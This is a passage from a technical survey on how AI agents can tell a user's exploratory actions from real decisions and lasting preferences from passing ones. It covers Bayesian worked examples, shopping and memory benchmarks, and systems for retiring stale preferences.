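A user who rewrites a sentence and then restores the old wording shows that the new wording was a trial. A booking gives no such sign at the time. The Porto user searched, opened nine hotel pages, reopened two and booked one. They could have left the same record whether they had settled on the quiet hotel or were holding a room while they kept looking.

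### What one choice is worth if the user may be exploring

The Porto calculation assumed that the user was choosing a hotel to keep. Suppose instead that there is an even chance that they were exploring, and that a user who is exploring picks one of the two hotels at random. The chance of booking the quiet hotel is then an average over the two cases:

If the user prefers quiet: 0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.69

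If the user prefers central: 0.5 × 0.12 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.31

From the same starting belief of 0.50, Bayes' rule gives

(0.50 × 0.69) / (0.50 × 0.69 + 0.50 × 0.31) = 0.69

After the booking, the belief that the user prefers quiet now rises to 0.69 instead of 0.88, half the original increase. The size of the increase depends on the chance that the user was exploring.

| Chance that the user was exploring | Belief that they prefer quiet, after the booking |
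|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.8 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 0.50 |

The agent can't tell which row applies from the user's choice of the quiet hotel. An exploring user picks it half the time, and a decided user whose taste the agent doesn't yet know is just as likely to pick it. The agent has to estimate the chance that the user is exploring from the rest of the session or from what other users do.

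An agent can base its starting estimate on the share of visitors who show any sign of buying. *SimGym* (2026) describes simulated shoppers for testing changes to online shops, and sets the mix of buyers and browsers by how often real shoppers of the same kind added something to their cart. If 15% did, three of every 20 simulated shoppers come to buy and the rest come to browse. That rate describes visits, but the agent needs a rate for bookings. A travel site could start from the share of bookings that its customers later cancel, although people also cancel because their plans change.

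The assumption of random picks is also too simple, because people who are exploring often choose what they haven't tried. Suppose an exploring user has a 70% chance of booking the kind of hotel they don't usually like. If the user is as likely to be exploring as not, the belief that they prefer quiet then rises only to 0.59. If exploring users partly follow their taste, the belief ends up between 0.69 and 0.88.

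### Signs in a run of actions

| Sign | Suggests exploring | Suggests choosing | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | Options that differ in price, area and type | A few similar options | Some people compare widely before every purchase |
| Queries | Searches that jump between subjects | Searches that add detail, such as "with a lift" | The user may have narrowed the search on another site |
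| Returns | Keeps moving on to new options | Reopens one or two options before acting | They forgot a price, or wanted to show someone the page |
| Time | Short looks at many pages | Long looks at the finalists | They left the desk, or know the area and decide fast |
| Final act | Cheap, or easy to reverse | Expensive, or hard to reverse | Some people always pay for free cancellation, and a final purchase can still be a first try |

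Most of these signs suggest that the Porto user was choosing. The user spent 27 minutes on nine pages, went back to two with nearly the same price, and booked one of them five minutes later. The order is more informative than the number of pages, because nine pages opened after the booking would suggest that the user was still looking.

The log holds only one search, so it gives no evidence about narrowing. Even a log with many searches may miss narrowing that happened before it began. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of more than 14 million search requests from AI agents, found that the first query in a session was often already a reworded version of an earlier one. Someone who has asked a chatbot for advice before visiting a travel site may also start with a precise query and look more decided than they are. The same analysis labeled each session with a single dominant intent.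 Because some sessions are mixed, it treated the results as trends across many sessions. A single label would fit the Porto session badly if the user explored until 20:31 and then began to choose.

Alméras and colleagues found that people also repeat an option while they are only learning about it, so returning to a page is weaker evidence of a decision than it seems.

The agent can probably learn most from the user's final action, because a mistake there can cost the user money. As an invented example, suppose that 60% of users who have decided take a non-refundable rate, compared with 10% of those still exploring. If the Porto user took the non-refundable rate, the probability that they were exploring falls from 0.50 to 0.14, and the probability that they prefer quiet rises to 0.83. If they took free cancellation, the probability that they were exploring rises to 0.69, and the probability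 that they prefer quiet falls to 0.62. The agent should therefore record the terms of a booking along with the hotel.

Users may keep exploring after an act that looks like a commitment. *UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, includes three consecutive visits by a real shopper. On the first, the shopper put a brow mascara and an eye cream in the cart. On the second, they looked at a makeup primer and left. On the third, they bought an eyeshadow and then kept opening product pages. An agent that counted each cart addition as a decision would have recorded two choices on the first visit, though the shopper bought neither item in the three visits. The browsing after the purchase is harder to interpret, since the shopper may have doubted the eyeshadow or wanted something to go with it.

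These signs also aren't independent. Being careful makes a person open many pages, spend a long time on them and return to several.

### Picking the purchase from what the user viewed

The largest relevant experiment tests how well an agent can predict a user's decision when it knows what the user considered. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,648 shopping sessions from a platform where people watch short videos and livestreams and can buy products without leaving. In each session, the user made at least two different searches, viewed products or media at least ten times, and bought something within 30 minutes of the first search. The user also viewed at least nine other products in the same category as the one they bought.

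The model receives one of the user's queries, some of their activity from the previous 60 days, and a list of about 14 products the user viewed in the session. It has to name the one they bought. A random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

The researchers compared two queries from each session. The vague query is the earliest one that fits the purchase, such as "campus ootd" ("ootd" stands for "outfit of the day"). The refined query is the last one before the purchase that specifies the kind of product, such as "oversized long-sleeve". GPT-4.1 identified both queries, and its pair exactly matched the human annotators' pair in 93 of 100 sessions.

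Eight language models picked the right product first 22.1% to 25.6% of the time when given the vague query in a single prompt. With the refined query, they did so 33.9% to 37.4% of the time, or 35.7% to 43.3% when they could also look up product details and search the history over several steps. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | First choice correct |
|---|---|
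| Vague query, history, random alternatives | 95.9% |
| Vague query, no history, viewed alternatives | 23.8% |
| Vague query, history, viewed alternatives | 25.6% |
| Vague query rewritten with the help of history, viewed alternatives | 26.4% |
| Refined query, no history, viewed alternatives | 33.4% |
| Refined query, history, viewed alternatives | 37.4% |
| Refined query, history and search tools, viewed alternatives | 43.3% |

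The fall from 95.9% to 25.6% shows how much the alternatives matter. When they are random products from the whole dataset, the model only has to find the one that fits the query, which is like picking the quiet Porto hotel from a list of rooms in other cities. Choosing among products that the user seriously considered is harder because the model has to work out why the user preferred one to the rest. A high score in a test with random alternatives is therefore poor evidence that an agent can infer a user's taste.

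The user's refined query helped far more than their history. For GPT-5.2, replacing the vague query with the refined one added 11.8 percentage points, while adding 60 records of past activity to the vague query added 1.8. But the user wrote the refined query later in the session, possibly after finding the product they wanted, so it may partly describe a decision they had already made. An agent that starts work on the first message wouldn't have that information.

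People found the task hard too. On 100 of the sessions, human judges picked the purchased item 34% of the time with the vague query and 40% with the refined one, while GPT-5.2 scored 25% and 38%. People may be better at guessing what a vague query means, although a nine-point gap on 100 sessions could be partly luck. With the refined query, the two scored nearly the same, and both were still wrong more often than right. Some of what decided these purchases was probably not in the record.

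#### Why history helped so little

The histories do contain useful information. Yang and colleagues also tested UniSAR, a conventional recommender trained on the platform's earlier searches and purchases. With the vague query, adding the history raised its accuracy from 14.1% to 25.9%, slightly above the best single-prompt result from a language model.

Tests on 500 sessions showed that the language models also made some use of the histories. When the researchers shuffled the histories, accuracy fell from 24.2% to 21.9% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 22.7% to 20.5% for Qwen3-235B. In another test, the model compared the purchased product with one rejected product at a time. GPT-5.2 was right 70.8% of the time with the query alone, 68.1% with another user's history and 83.1% with the user's own. Only the user's own history improved accuracy, which suggests that the models had not simply memorized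 which products go with which queries.

A gain of 12 points in pairs is consistent with a gain of only two in first choices, because to rank the purchased product first, the model has to place it above all 13 or so others, including the few that the user found hardest to reject. GPT-5.2 put the purchase among its top five 78% of the time. History may help more with ruling out poor matches than with choosing among the last few options, so it may be less useful once a user has narrowed nine hotels to two.

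Increasing the history from 60 records to 240 slightly lowered accuracy for both models tested. Replacing the raw records with a list of extracted preferences raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 22.9% to 24.8% but didn't change GPT-5.2's.

Yang and colleagues address vague queries by first having a model rewrite them, using up to 20 records from the same product category. In one session, the user typed "cloves, rosemary for haircare". Models that matched the words literally recommended raw cloves and rosemary. The rewriting model used the history to turn the query into "rosemary hair growth oil", the kind of product the user later bought.

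Rewriting the query produced a small gain across the eight models, averaging 1.7 points (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 2.6). For GPT-5.2, it closed less than a tenth of the gap between the vague query and the user's own refined one. Letting the models search over several steps without rewriting the query added almost as much, 1.6 points.

An agent can also look at the user's history only when the current session is ambiguous. *IntPro* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to decide when to look. In the paper's example, a reader who highlights a technical term may want a definition, a comparison with related terms, or the term's origin. The model either answers directly or writes out several possible explanations of the action and searches the user's past for records with similar explanations. In tests on reading, dialogue and social media posts, choosing when to search gave better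 results than always or never searching. For the Lisbon request, the agent would search for both "wants a hotel where they can sleep" and "wants to walk to the sights", and see which one the user's earlier trips resemble.

#### What the benchmark leaves open

The data come from one platform with limited coverage of languages and regions. Yang and colleagues also point out that a purchase is an imperfect measure of preference, since it depends on what the platform ranked highly and what was in stock. The lists of products are fixed, so a model can't ask the user a question or respond to a price change. The users were unusually active, with at least five interactions on each of the previous 30 days.

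The Porto session would not have qualified because it took 36 minutes, had one search, and left eight hotels unbooked instead of the required nine. The researchers also checked longer gaps between search and purchase, using 1,000 pairs for each range. The purchase matched the search in 21.4% of pairs up to 30 minutes apart, 9.2% of those between 30 minutes and two hours, and 4.1% of those between two and 24 hours. An agent that links each purchase to the latest search will therefore often be wrong, even within half an hour. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the matched pairs fell only slightly as the gap grew, but the longest range had only about 41 matched pairs.

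The benchmark has two further gaps as a test of telling trial from decision. Every session ends in a purchase, and the scoring treats that purchase as what the user wanted, though someone who buys a four-dollar moisturizer may only be trying it. The models also had no data on how the user behaved during the session, such as which product they reopened or looked at longest. That data might separate the finalists better than two months of history does, but this experiment didn't test it.

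Newer models alone may not close the gap. GPT-5.5, the latest model Yang and colleagues tested, scored 25.4% with the vague query and 37.2% with the refined one, almost the same as GPT-5.2.

### Predicting exploration from behaviour

A recommender that can tell when someone wants something new can adjust what it shows. Wang, Soldo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Item Dissimilarities*, built a classifier to detect this intent on YouTube. Since they couldn't ask users what they wanted, they counted a user as having an exploration intent on a page of recommendations if the user watched a video from a channel they had never watched before. The classifier predicted this from past viewing, the current session, the time of day and the day of the week.

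When a page where the user went on to try a new channel is paired with one where they didn't, the model gives the first a higher probability of exploration 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The probabilities were close to right on average, with a ratio of predicted to actual exploration of 0.97. An agent could use such a probability in the hotel calculation instead of the even chance.

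Users were more likely to explore late in a long session, perhaps because they had caught up with the channels they follow. They were less likely to explore if they usually finished the videos they started. On a shopping site, users may explore less late in a long session, because they have seen the options and are about to buy. A classifier trained on one kind of activity could therefore make systematic errors on another.

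In a sample of ten users, predicted intent varied a good deal by hour but much less from day to day. Some people explored more than others, and each person's level stayed roughly the same. This supports judging the breadth of a search against the user's own habits, since nine hotel pages may be a wide search for one person and a quick look for another.

The definition captures only part of exploration. A user who opens a new channel because a friend sent the link isn't exploring, while one who tries an unusual video from a familiar channel may be. Users can also explore only what the site shows them. The predictions were still useful. On the top 20% or so of pages by predicted chance of exploring, the new system showed roughly as many unfamiliar channels as the old one, and users watched 4% more from them. Daily users across the platform rose by 0.05%, which the researchers consider important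 at YouTube's size.

### Labelling steps from the actions alone

Researchers who study AI agents also want to label exploration, in the agents' own steps. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, did so without looking at the agent's reasoning. Their agents move around a grid with unseen squares and have to complete tasks in a certain order. At each step, the researchers work out what a sensible agent could be doing:

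- If no known task is ready to complete, the agent has to explore.
- If the final goal is ready, the agent should go to it.
- If some other task is ready and no unseen squares remain within reach, the agent should go and complete that task.
- If a task is ready and there are still unseen squares, either is reasonable.

A step counts as an error if it brings the agent no closer to anything useful or adds to its wandering in circles. In the last situation, the method counts the error against both exploration and the use of known information, because the actions don't show which the agent was attempting. A successful step can also serve both, as when an agent crosses unseen squares on the shortest way back to a task.

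Most hotel searches resemble that last situation. After the Porto user had found one acceptable hotel, booking it or looking further would both have made sense. The method also needs a full description of the grid's state. A travel site can record which pages a user viewed, but not what they still needed to find out.

Agents that perform equally well can differ in how much they explore. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both completed every task, but Gemini spent more of its steps exploring in the second half of a run. Claude avoided unseen squares even when crossing them would not have made the route longer. How much someone explores may therefore reflect their style more than their uncertainty.

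Simple counting rules designed for agents can go wrong when applied to people. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) classifies it as an error when an agent in a simulated shop clicks "back to search" three or more times without completing a purchase. That may be a fair sign that a program is stuck. But a person who compares nine hotels by opening search results one by one would trigger the rule by about the fourth, even though this is an ordinary way to compare hotels.

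In *Agent-Editing World Model*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to sort each step into three kinds. A critical step closes an important gap or makes a necessary change, an exploratory one reduces uncertainty or tests a plausible path, and a noisy one does little or leads the wrong way. Another model first labelled steps from successful runs, with access to each run's outcome. The trained model then had to predict those labels before each step took place.

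The researchers scored it using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each kind of step and reaches 100% only if every label is right. On 3,000 decisions it scored 70.5%, against 59.9% for the best general-purpose model they tested. It did best on software engineering, at 77.8%, and worst on web search, at 60.9%.

Search is the task closest to a user's browsing, and there the model could read the reasoning that the other agent wrote before each step. A user's log has no such reasoning, so labelling single clicks as exploratory or decisive is likely to be even less accurate. However, an agent that labels the steps after the session ends can take the outcome into account.

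### Users who revise a request midway

In a conversation, users often state what they want bit by bit and change it as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) distinguish three kinds of change. Users reveal a detail when they add something that was true all along, such as "I am vegan" after asking for a restaurant. They revise a detail when they replace it, for example by changing New York to Brooklyn. They switch tasks when they move on to something related, such as booking a table at the restaurant they have found.

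To test models on such conversations, the researchers built each one backwards from an ordinary test question with a known answer. The earlier messages contain details that the user later replaces or related tasks, and the last message always completes the original question. The right final answer therefore stays the same, and any loss of accuracy comes from the conversation. The table shows the results for GPT 5.5. Each kind of change happened twice, so the last row has six changes over seven messages.

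| How the user gave the request | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 99.0% | 80.0% | 65.0% | 86.0% |
| Details revealed over time | 96.0% | 76.0% | 46.0% | 80.0% |
| Details revised | 97.0% | 77.0% | 61.0% | 90.0% |
| Task switched | 87.5% | 65.0% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| All three | 80.5% | 71.0% | 57.0% | 80.0% |

Revisions alone reduce performance only slightly. In software they even seem to help, but the difference is only two tasks out of 50. Tack and colleagues conclude that switching is consistently the hardest change. That holds for maths and database queries, but in web search GPT 5.5's performance dropped far more when the user revealed details gradually than when the user switched. An example of gradual detail is someone who asks for "somewhere to stay in Lisbon" and adds the rest later.

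Part of the problem is keeping track of the request. When asked after each message what the user currently wanted, GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time in maths conversations with two revisions, but only 82% in those with two switches. Restating the full current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's accuracy on database queries with switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it got everything at once. These restatements were always correct because they came from the script. An agent would have to write its own and could get them wrong.

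The simulated users are easier to follow than real ones because each message contains one kind of change and most begin with a stock phrase such as "Wait, I forgot to mention". The researchers score only the final answer. They acknowledge that real users may revise one thing while switching to another, and that their simulated users all write in a similar style.

The test also assumes that a new value permanently replaces the old one. In one of the paper's examples, the user asks for a restaurant in New York and then writes "How about Brooklyn?" The researchers count this as a revision. A real user might mean it that way, but might also be narrowing the search, since Brooklyn is part of New York, or just checking what Brooklyn has before deciding.

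Suppose the Lisbon user asks for a quiet hotel and, after seeing three, writes "what about the centre?" An agent that replaces "quiet" with "central" has treated a question as a decision. If the user then goes back to the second quiet hotel, the agent may have dropped it. An agent loses little by showing some central hotels, keeping the quiet ones, and recording that the user has asked about both and chosen neither. When the user books one, the agent also has a better record than it had for Porto, because it knows the user looked at both kinds on purpose.

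## Telling lasting preferences from passing interests

A user can deliberately choose something they want only once. The Porto user would be an example if they wanted quiet only because of a meeting the next morning. To identify a lasting preference, the agent needs evidence from more than one occasion. It also needs to notice when that evidence is out of date, or it will act on a stale preference, one that has ended or changed since the agent inferred it.

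### Three picks in one session or in three

With an even chance that the user was exploring, one quiet booking raised the agent's belief that they prefer quiet from 0.50 to 0.69. Suppose the user now picks a quiet hotel over a central one at a similar price three times, for three trips planned in three separate sessions. They may have been exploring in some sessions and choosing in others, so the agent applies the even chance afresh each time. The probability of each pick is 0.69 if they prefer quiet and 0.31 if they prefer central. After all three, the belief that they prefer quiet is

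0.69³ / (0.69³ + 0.31³) = 0.92

Now suppose they make all three picks in one session, for three stops on a single tour. If they were exploring that evening, they may have been exploring throughout, so the agent applies the even chance once, to the whole session:

If the user prefers quiet: 0.5 × 0.88³ + 0.5 × 0.50³ = 0.403

If the user prefers central: 0.5 × 0.12³ + 0.5 × 0.50³ = 0.063

The belief is then 0.403 / (0.403 + 0.063) = 0.86.

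The gap between 0.92 and 0.86 is small because three matching picks suggest that the user wasn't picking at random. They lower the chance that the user was exploring from 0.50 to 0.27. If one of the three picks had been central, the belief would be 0.69 for separate sessions and 0.61 for a single session.

But people who explore may repeat a pick instead of choosing at random, as they did in Alméras and colleagues' experiment. If an exploring user picks the same kind of hotel all evening, three quiet picks in one session give a belief of only 0.70, hardly more than a single booking does. Picks in three separate sessions still give 0.92.

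Neither calculation includes the number of days between picks. Spacing helps because it makes a single cause less likely to explain all the picks. Three evenings spent planning the same tour are three separate sessions, but as evidence they are closer to one. Picks for unrelated trips can also share a cause, as when a user who sleeps badly for a month books quiet rooms for three different trips during that month. The strongest evidence comes from occasions that differ in both purpose and date.

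### Letting old events fade

The calculation so far treats a booking from last week and one from three years ago as equally informative. The usual correction is to let each event lose weight with age:

weight = 0.5^(age / half-life)

If the half-life is 30 days, an event from 90 days ago has 1/8 the weight of one from today. Ten such events have a combined weight of 1.25, compared with 2 for two events from today. An agent using these weights would favour pottery for a user who liked ten sourdough videos 90 days ago and two pottery videos today.

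*Zengram-Lite* (2026), a memory system that runs inside a web browser, gives each stored fact a confidence and an importance. Confidence rises when the system sees the fact again and falls when it sees evidence against it. Importance decays with a half-life that the developer sets, so an untouched fact gradually ranks lower. Keeping the two numbers separate is sensible because a fact can become less prominent without becoming less likely to be true.

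Decay works badly for facts that matter for years but rarely come up. If a user mentions a nut allergy once, a 30-day half-life reduces the remark's weight from 1 to about 0.0002 after a year, and an agent that drops low-weight entries could order a dish containing nuts. The same happens with a ski trip that a user books every January. By December, the last booking weighs almost nothing, and five years of bookings together weigh barely more than the latest one. A longer half-life gives too much weight to interests that have passed. With a half-life of 365 days, 20 searches for a car-shipping company still have a combined weight of about 10 a year after the car arrived.

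The Porto booking was 70 days old when the user asked about Lisbon, so its weight would be 0.20. One way to apply the weight is as an exponent on the booking's effect on the odds. The factor of 2.23 then shrinks to 1.17, and the estimated probability that the user prefers quiet falls from 0.69 to 0.54. But the log contains no hotel bookings after March. The user had no occasion to repeat the choice or choose differently, so the gap is not evidence that the preference changed. For hotels, it would make more sense to measure age in trips than in days.

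A more principled method asks how likely the preference is to have changed. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *HabitusMem*, write the agent's belief as a repeated two-step update. The agent first allows for the chance that the user has changed since the last observation, and then applies Bayes' rule to the new one. If there is a 10% chance that the Porto user's taste has switched since March, the first step gives

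0.9 × 0.69 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.65

An allergy almost never changes, so the agent's belief about it stays the same no matter how long ago the user mentioned it. A plan for next weekend is almost certainly over within a month.

The hard part is then deciding what kind of fact each one is. In tests for *Ground Truth First* (2026), an evaluation of agent memory over long periods, the system put 120 of 161 facts (75%) in the expected volatility class. In one error, it filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health. When the user later caught a cold, the replacement step worked as designed and overwrote the allergy with the cold.

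### How interests moved over a month

Jiang and colleagues traced how each user's engagement with a category of content rose or fell across the million social-media events behind PersonaMem-v3. They sorted 1,554 sustained trajectories into four patterns.

| Pattern | Share | What happened | How an agent should treat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforced | 77% | The user kept coming back | Usually safe as a lasting preference |
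| Diminishing | 13% | Engagement faded | Give it less weight |
| Emerging | 8% | Engagement grew into a new focus | Notice it early, while the signal is small |
| Bursty | 1% | A short spike | Treat it as one episode unless it returns |

These shares suggest that continuity is a fair default, since about one trajectory in eight fades. But they don't mean that 77% of what people do reflects a lasting preference, because the analysis covers only sustained trajectories. That probably excludes many brief interests, and Lyu and colleagues found that one-off intents dominated most people's phone records. The data also span only 30 days, so someone's interest in ski videos counts as reinforced if they watch them throughout January, even if they stop in March.

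The users' histories are also composites of different people's, so the person whose interest seems to fade may not be the person who started it. Engagement also depends on what the feed shows. If the platform stops recommending pottery, the user's engagement with pottery falls whether or not they have lost interest.

### Acting on a preference that has ended

PersonaMem-v3 also tests what models do once a short-term interest is over. The user asks an ordinary question, and a judge records whether the answer still relies on that interest. Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of giving a model the user's history.

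With one method, a written memory, the model read the history in chunks and added, edited, merged and removed entries in a running profile. GPT-5.5 used an outdated preference in 25.7% of cases with this memory and in 51.4% with Mem0, a commercial system that stores short dated facts and fetches the few closest in meaning to each request. Coding agents that searched the user's files themselves used an outdated preference in 37% to 40% of cases. In typical failures, the answer centred on something the user had finished with, such as shipping a car, planning a cruise or practising Spanish.

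The written memory scored about 80% on this test overall, compared with 73% for GPT-5.5 with the entire history in its prompt. Rewriting the profile probably helps because each rewrite is a chance to drop interests that have ended. But rewriting also loses things the user may still need. When users vaguely described an old post and asked the model to find it, GPT-5.5 succeeded 48.8% of the time with the full history, 25.7% with Mem0 and 6.2% with the written memory. On a related test, in which the model ranked posts both before and after a short-term interest expired, Mem0 scored 57.7 and the written memory 46.2. A memory that quickly drops passing interests may serve the user less well while those interests last.

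#### Why search by topic finds old facts

A search by meaning ranks each stored fact by how closely its text resembles the request. Suppose a user planned a cruise in June and left ten notes about luggage for it, such as "wants a cabin bag that fits under a bunk". In July they wrote "home at last, never again". In September they ask what to pack for a weekend away. The ten notes match the request well. The July message marked the end of the interest, but it mentions neither packing nor a cruise, so the search may never return it. *PACMI* (2026) observes that a stale memory can remain highly relevant to the topic.

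Three features of such a search make this worse:

- **Repetition.** An interest that lasted for months leaves many entries, while the change that ended it may leave one. *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark for outdated facts in agent memory, found that similarity search favours entrenched facts, according to *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026).
- **Missing end dates.** Mem0's facts had dates, but the date on "is planning a cruise" shows when the plan was current and leaves open when it stopped.
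- **Mixed results.** Even when the search returns both the old fact and the new one, the model has to choose. In the traces that *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) examined, agents with no dates or sources to go by averaged the two values, asked the user, or picked the old one.

A stronger model may not fix this by itself. *STALE* (2026) tested assistants on 400 scenarios in which something the user said implied that an earlier memory no longer held. Models that recognized a memory as outdated did not always act on the new situation. Requests that assumed the old fact was still true also easily misled them. An agent might therefore recognize that a user now likes to stay in the centre, but still search for quiet streets when the user writes "find me the usual sort of place".

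An agent can also correct a stored preference but keep an outdated conclusion it drew from it. From "prefers quiet hotels", for example, it might conclude that the user avoids nightlife, and store that too. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) tested this with 462 questions asked after a correction. When the system corrected the original fact but left the conclusion in memory, 90.7% of answers were right. Removing the conclusion as well raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the errors came mostly from the conclusion's content, not its length.

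*When Nothing Announces the Change* cites a benchmark in which agents following outdated records of how to do a task could perform worse than agents with no memory. The paper also gives the example of an agent that recalls an earlier payment that looks identical to the new one, skips looking up the recipient, and sends the money to a stranger.

### Deleting, retiring or recording the change

Suppose a user who has booked quiet hotels for years writes, "The children sleep through anything now, so let's stay in the centre." The table shows what different kinds of memory might contain afterwards.

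| Kind of memory | What it holds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Append only | "Books quiet hotels" and "wants to stay in the centre" | A search may return only the first |
| Overwrite or delete | "Wants to stay in the centre" | A wrong deletion loses good information |
| Retire the old entry | Both, with the first marked as replaced by the second | The system must recognize that both concern the same thing |
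| Record the change | "From quiet to central, because the children sleep well, since May" | The system must detect the change |
| Beliefs with a status | Each claim with its evidence, scope and status | The agent may ignore the status |

#### Deletion and retirement

*When Does Memory Help?* provisionally recommends overwriting stored facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules. This suits an address, which normally has one current value, but a preference can vary with the situation. A user can want to stay somewhere quiet on work trips and in the centre on holiday, and a system that keeps one value per subject will switch back and forth between the two.

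In one method that *StaleBench* tested, a model kept, rewrote or deleted each of the five stored facts closest to each new statement. Outdated answers fell to 1.3%, but the model also deleted facts about other people and things that the new statement didn't affect. For 13.3% of facts, no version remained in the search results.

A model that rewrites memory can also add what it knows from elsewhere. In another *StaleBench* test, about a quarter of the top memories named a year later than 2020, beyond the period the source material covered. For the cyclist Peter Sagan, the model added a team that he later joined but the source never mentioned. Answers based on these memories were right 61.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for memories written by a smaller model. A model rewriting a user's profile could similarly add what people of that age or job usually like.

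Retiring an entry instead of deleting it avoids the permanent loss. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), each fact belongs to a named slot, such as "hotel location". When a newer active fact has the same slot, the system marks the older one as superseded and links it to its replacement. The original observations stay in the history. *Ground Truth First* used a similar rule, and with its curated memory the model correctly answered 120 of 123 questions about updated facts, including all 42 about current values. The paper also found that including retired entries in the prompt exposes the model to the old values again, so the system should normally leave them out.

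These are good results for facts with clear replacements. *MoM* (2026) explains why this database method is harder to apply to an agent. A database has fixed fields, but an agent has to work out from ordinary language which field a remark belongs to. If it files one remark under "hotel location" and the other under "noise", it will keep both as current. The model that updates the memory also makes mistakes, and the model that reads it doesn't have room to scan everything.

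#### TransMem: keeping the change itself

*TRANSMEM* (2026) stores each change as a record of its own, next to the ordinary facts. The paper's example is a user who likes short solo workouts, joins a hiking group, and comes to prefer longer outdoor activities with other people. The system works in four steps:

1. It sorts each message into a topic, such as the user's fitness routine. A message that fits a topic but mentions new people, places or activities becomes a possible sign of change.
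2. Once enough of these have accumulated, a language model compares them with older facts. Waiting reduces false alarms from a single odd message.
3. If the model finds a change, the system records the old preference, the new one, the reason, and the date from which the new one holds.
4. When a request arrives, the system finds the closest facts, then follows the links from those facts to any changes, and from one change to the next, until the links lose relevance to the request.

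The fourth step addresses the weakness of searching by topic. A request about exercise brings up the old fact about solo workouts, which leads to the change.

In tests on PersonaMem, an earlier benchmark of evolving preferences, the system had the best overall score with both models and both lengths of history. It beat the next best memory system by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. With the smaller model and shorter histories, it answered 56.8% of questions correctly, compared with 53.1% for the next best system. A version that stored only the facts did worst in all four settings. Searching the change records without following links gave 54.3%, so the links accounted for much of the gain.

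The gains are smallest on questions about users' latest preferences, where one might expect them to be largest. On the 689 such questions in the longer histories, the system scored 56.8% with the smaller model, against 56.6% for plain retrieval. With the larger model it scored 69.2%, slightly below the 70.5% of a rival memory system. It led by about five points when the model had to apply a preference to a situation the history didn't cover. Knowing why someone's preference changed may help more there than knowing what they now prefer. For example, a choir might suit someone who took up hiking for the company but not someone who took it up for their heart.

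The wait in the second step can also delay the agent's response to a real change. Waiting makes sense when a user happens to book one central hotel, but a user who writes "I've stopped eating meat" has reported a change in a single message. An agent could act on explicit statements at once and wait for repetition only when it has to infer the change from behaviour.

#### HabitusMem: beliefs with evidence, scope and status

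Lu and colleagues store the user's raw history rather than a finished profile. For each request, a small language model trained for this task reads the history and writes a short list of relevant beliefs. Each belief includes a claim about the user, the messages that support it, the situations in which it applies, and a status of active, superseded or retracted.

Superseded and retracted preferences are easy to confuse. A preference is superseded when the user comes to want something else. It is retracted when the user asks the assistant to stop using it, which they may do even though it is still true. In one test case, a user asks the assistant to forget that they love modernist architecture, and later asks for buildings to study before a renovation. Three of the four possible answers bring the preference back in different words. If the system had deleted the preference, the agent could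 not have known to avoid those answers.

On 5,000 questions from PersonaMem-v2, the system scored 53.7% with one agent and 48.4% with another. Both scores were nearly five points higher than with the next best compact memory, but lower than the 56.9% and 52.7% the agents reached with the full history. The full history is about 60 times as long as the list of beliefs, so the small loss may be acceptable where cost matters.

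Most of the gain came from training the model to write for the current request. Without the request, accuracy fell to about 40% and 34%. The evidence, scope and status fields added only 1.3 and 1.9 points over plain sentences produced with the same training. The test may also misstate how well the system tracks changing preferences, because the model read only the beginning of each history, typically less than a quarter of it. A version that read mostly recent messages did worse, by 3.1 points with one agent. Early evidence was apparently more useful than late evidence on this benchmark, which is odd for a test of changing preferences.

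Lu and colleagues also built a small test of ten cases for each field. The agents answered nine of ten cases correctly when a later preference had superseded an earlier one. When the user had retracted a preference, the agents answered only one or two of ten correctly, although the memory marked the retraction every time. The two agents differed on scope. When a preference applied only when the user was with a partner, and the user was alone, one agent was right in all ten cases and the other in two. A developer who relies on these labels therefore needs another safeguard, such as a program that removes retracted preferences from the options before the agent chooses.

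The scores of TransMem and HabitusMem come from different benchmarks and models, so they don't show which system is better. The two systems are also compatible, since a change record could serve as evidence for a belief.

### Repetition is not endorsement

All these systems have to decide when a repeated action has become a preference. *HABIT-Bench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests that decision directly. It contains histories for 114 synthetic users, with 37,152 sessions about food, finance, software and travel. In each of 3,328 new situations, a model has to choose among four actions. All four would satisfy the request, but the user's history supports only one.

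For each cooking habit, the user's history contains ten relevant sessions. In the first, the assistant lists some options, and in a much later session the user picks one. They reuse it with approval in three others. Two sessions show when the habit doesn't apply, and one contains a one-time exception. In another, the user considers an option without deciding, and in the last they reject a suggestion from the assistant.

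One user likes vegetables cut into diagonal slivers and has said so for several dishes. For a shared platter, they accepted uneven cubes in separate piles. They later accepted half-moons for one salad packed in advance, but said this shouldn't apply to other salads. Now they ask how to cut cucumber and carrot for a platter of raw vegetables. The agent should suggest cubes, because the user accepted them for a similar dish. It would wrongly choose slivers if it relied on the most frequent preference, or half-moons if it relied on the most recent one.

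The table gives the percentage of correct choices with Qwen3-235B-A22B, one of the two main models in the study. Random guessing would score 25%.

| What the model received | Food | Finance | Software | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 22.4 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 28.3 |
| Best of eight memory methods in that domain | 42.7 | 23.3 | 25.9 | 41.4 |
| The relevant sessions, picked out in advance | 58.3 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 55.5 |
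| The habit and the required action, spelled out | 98.4 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

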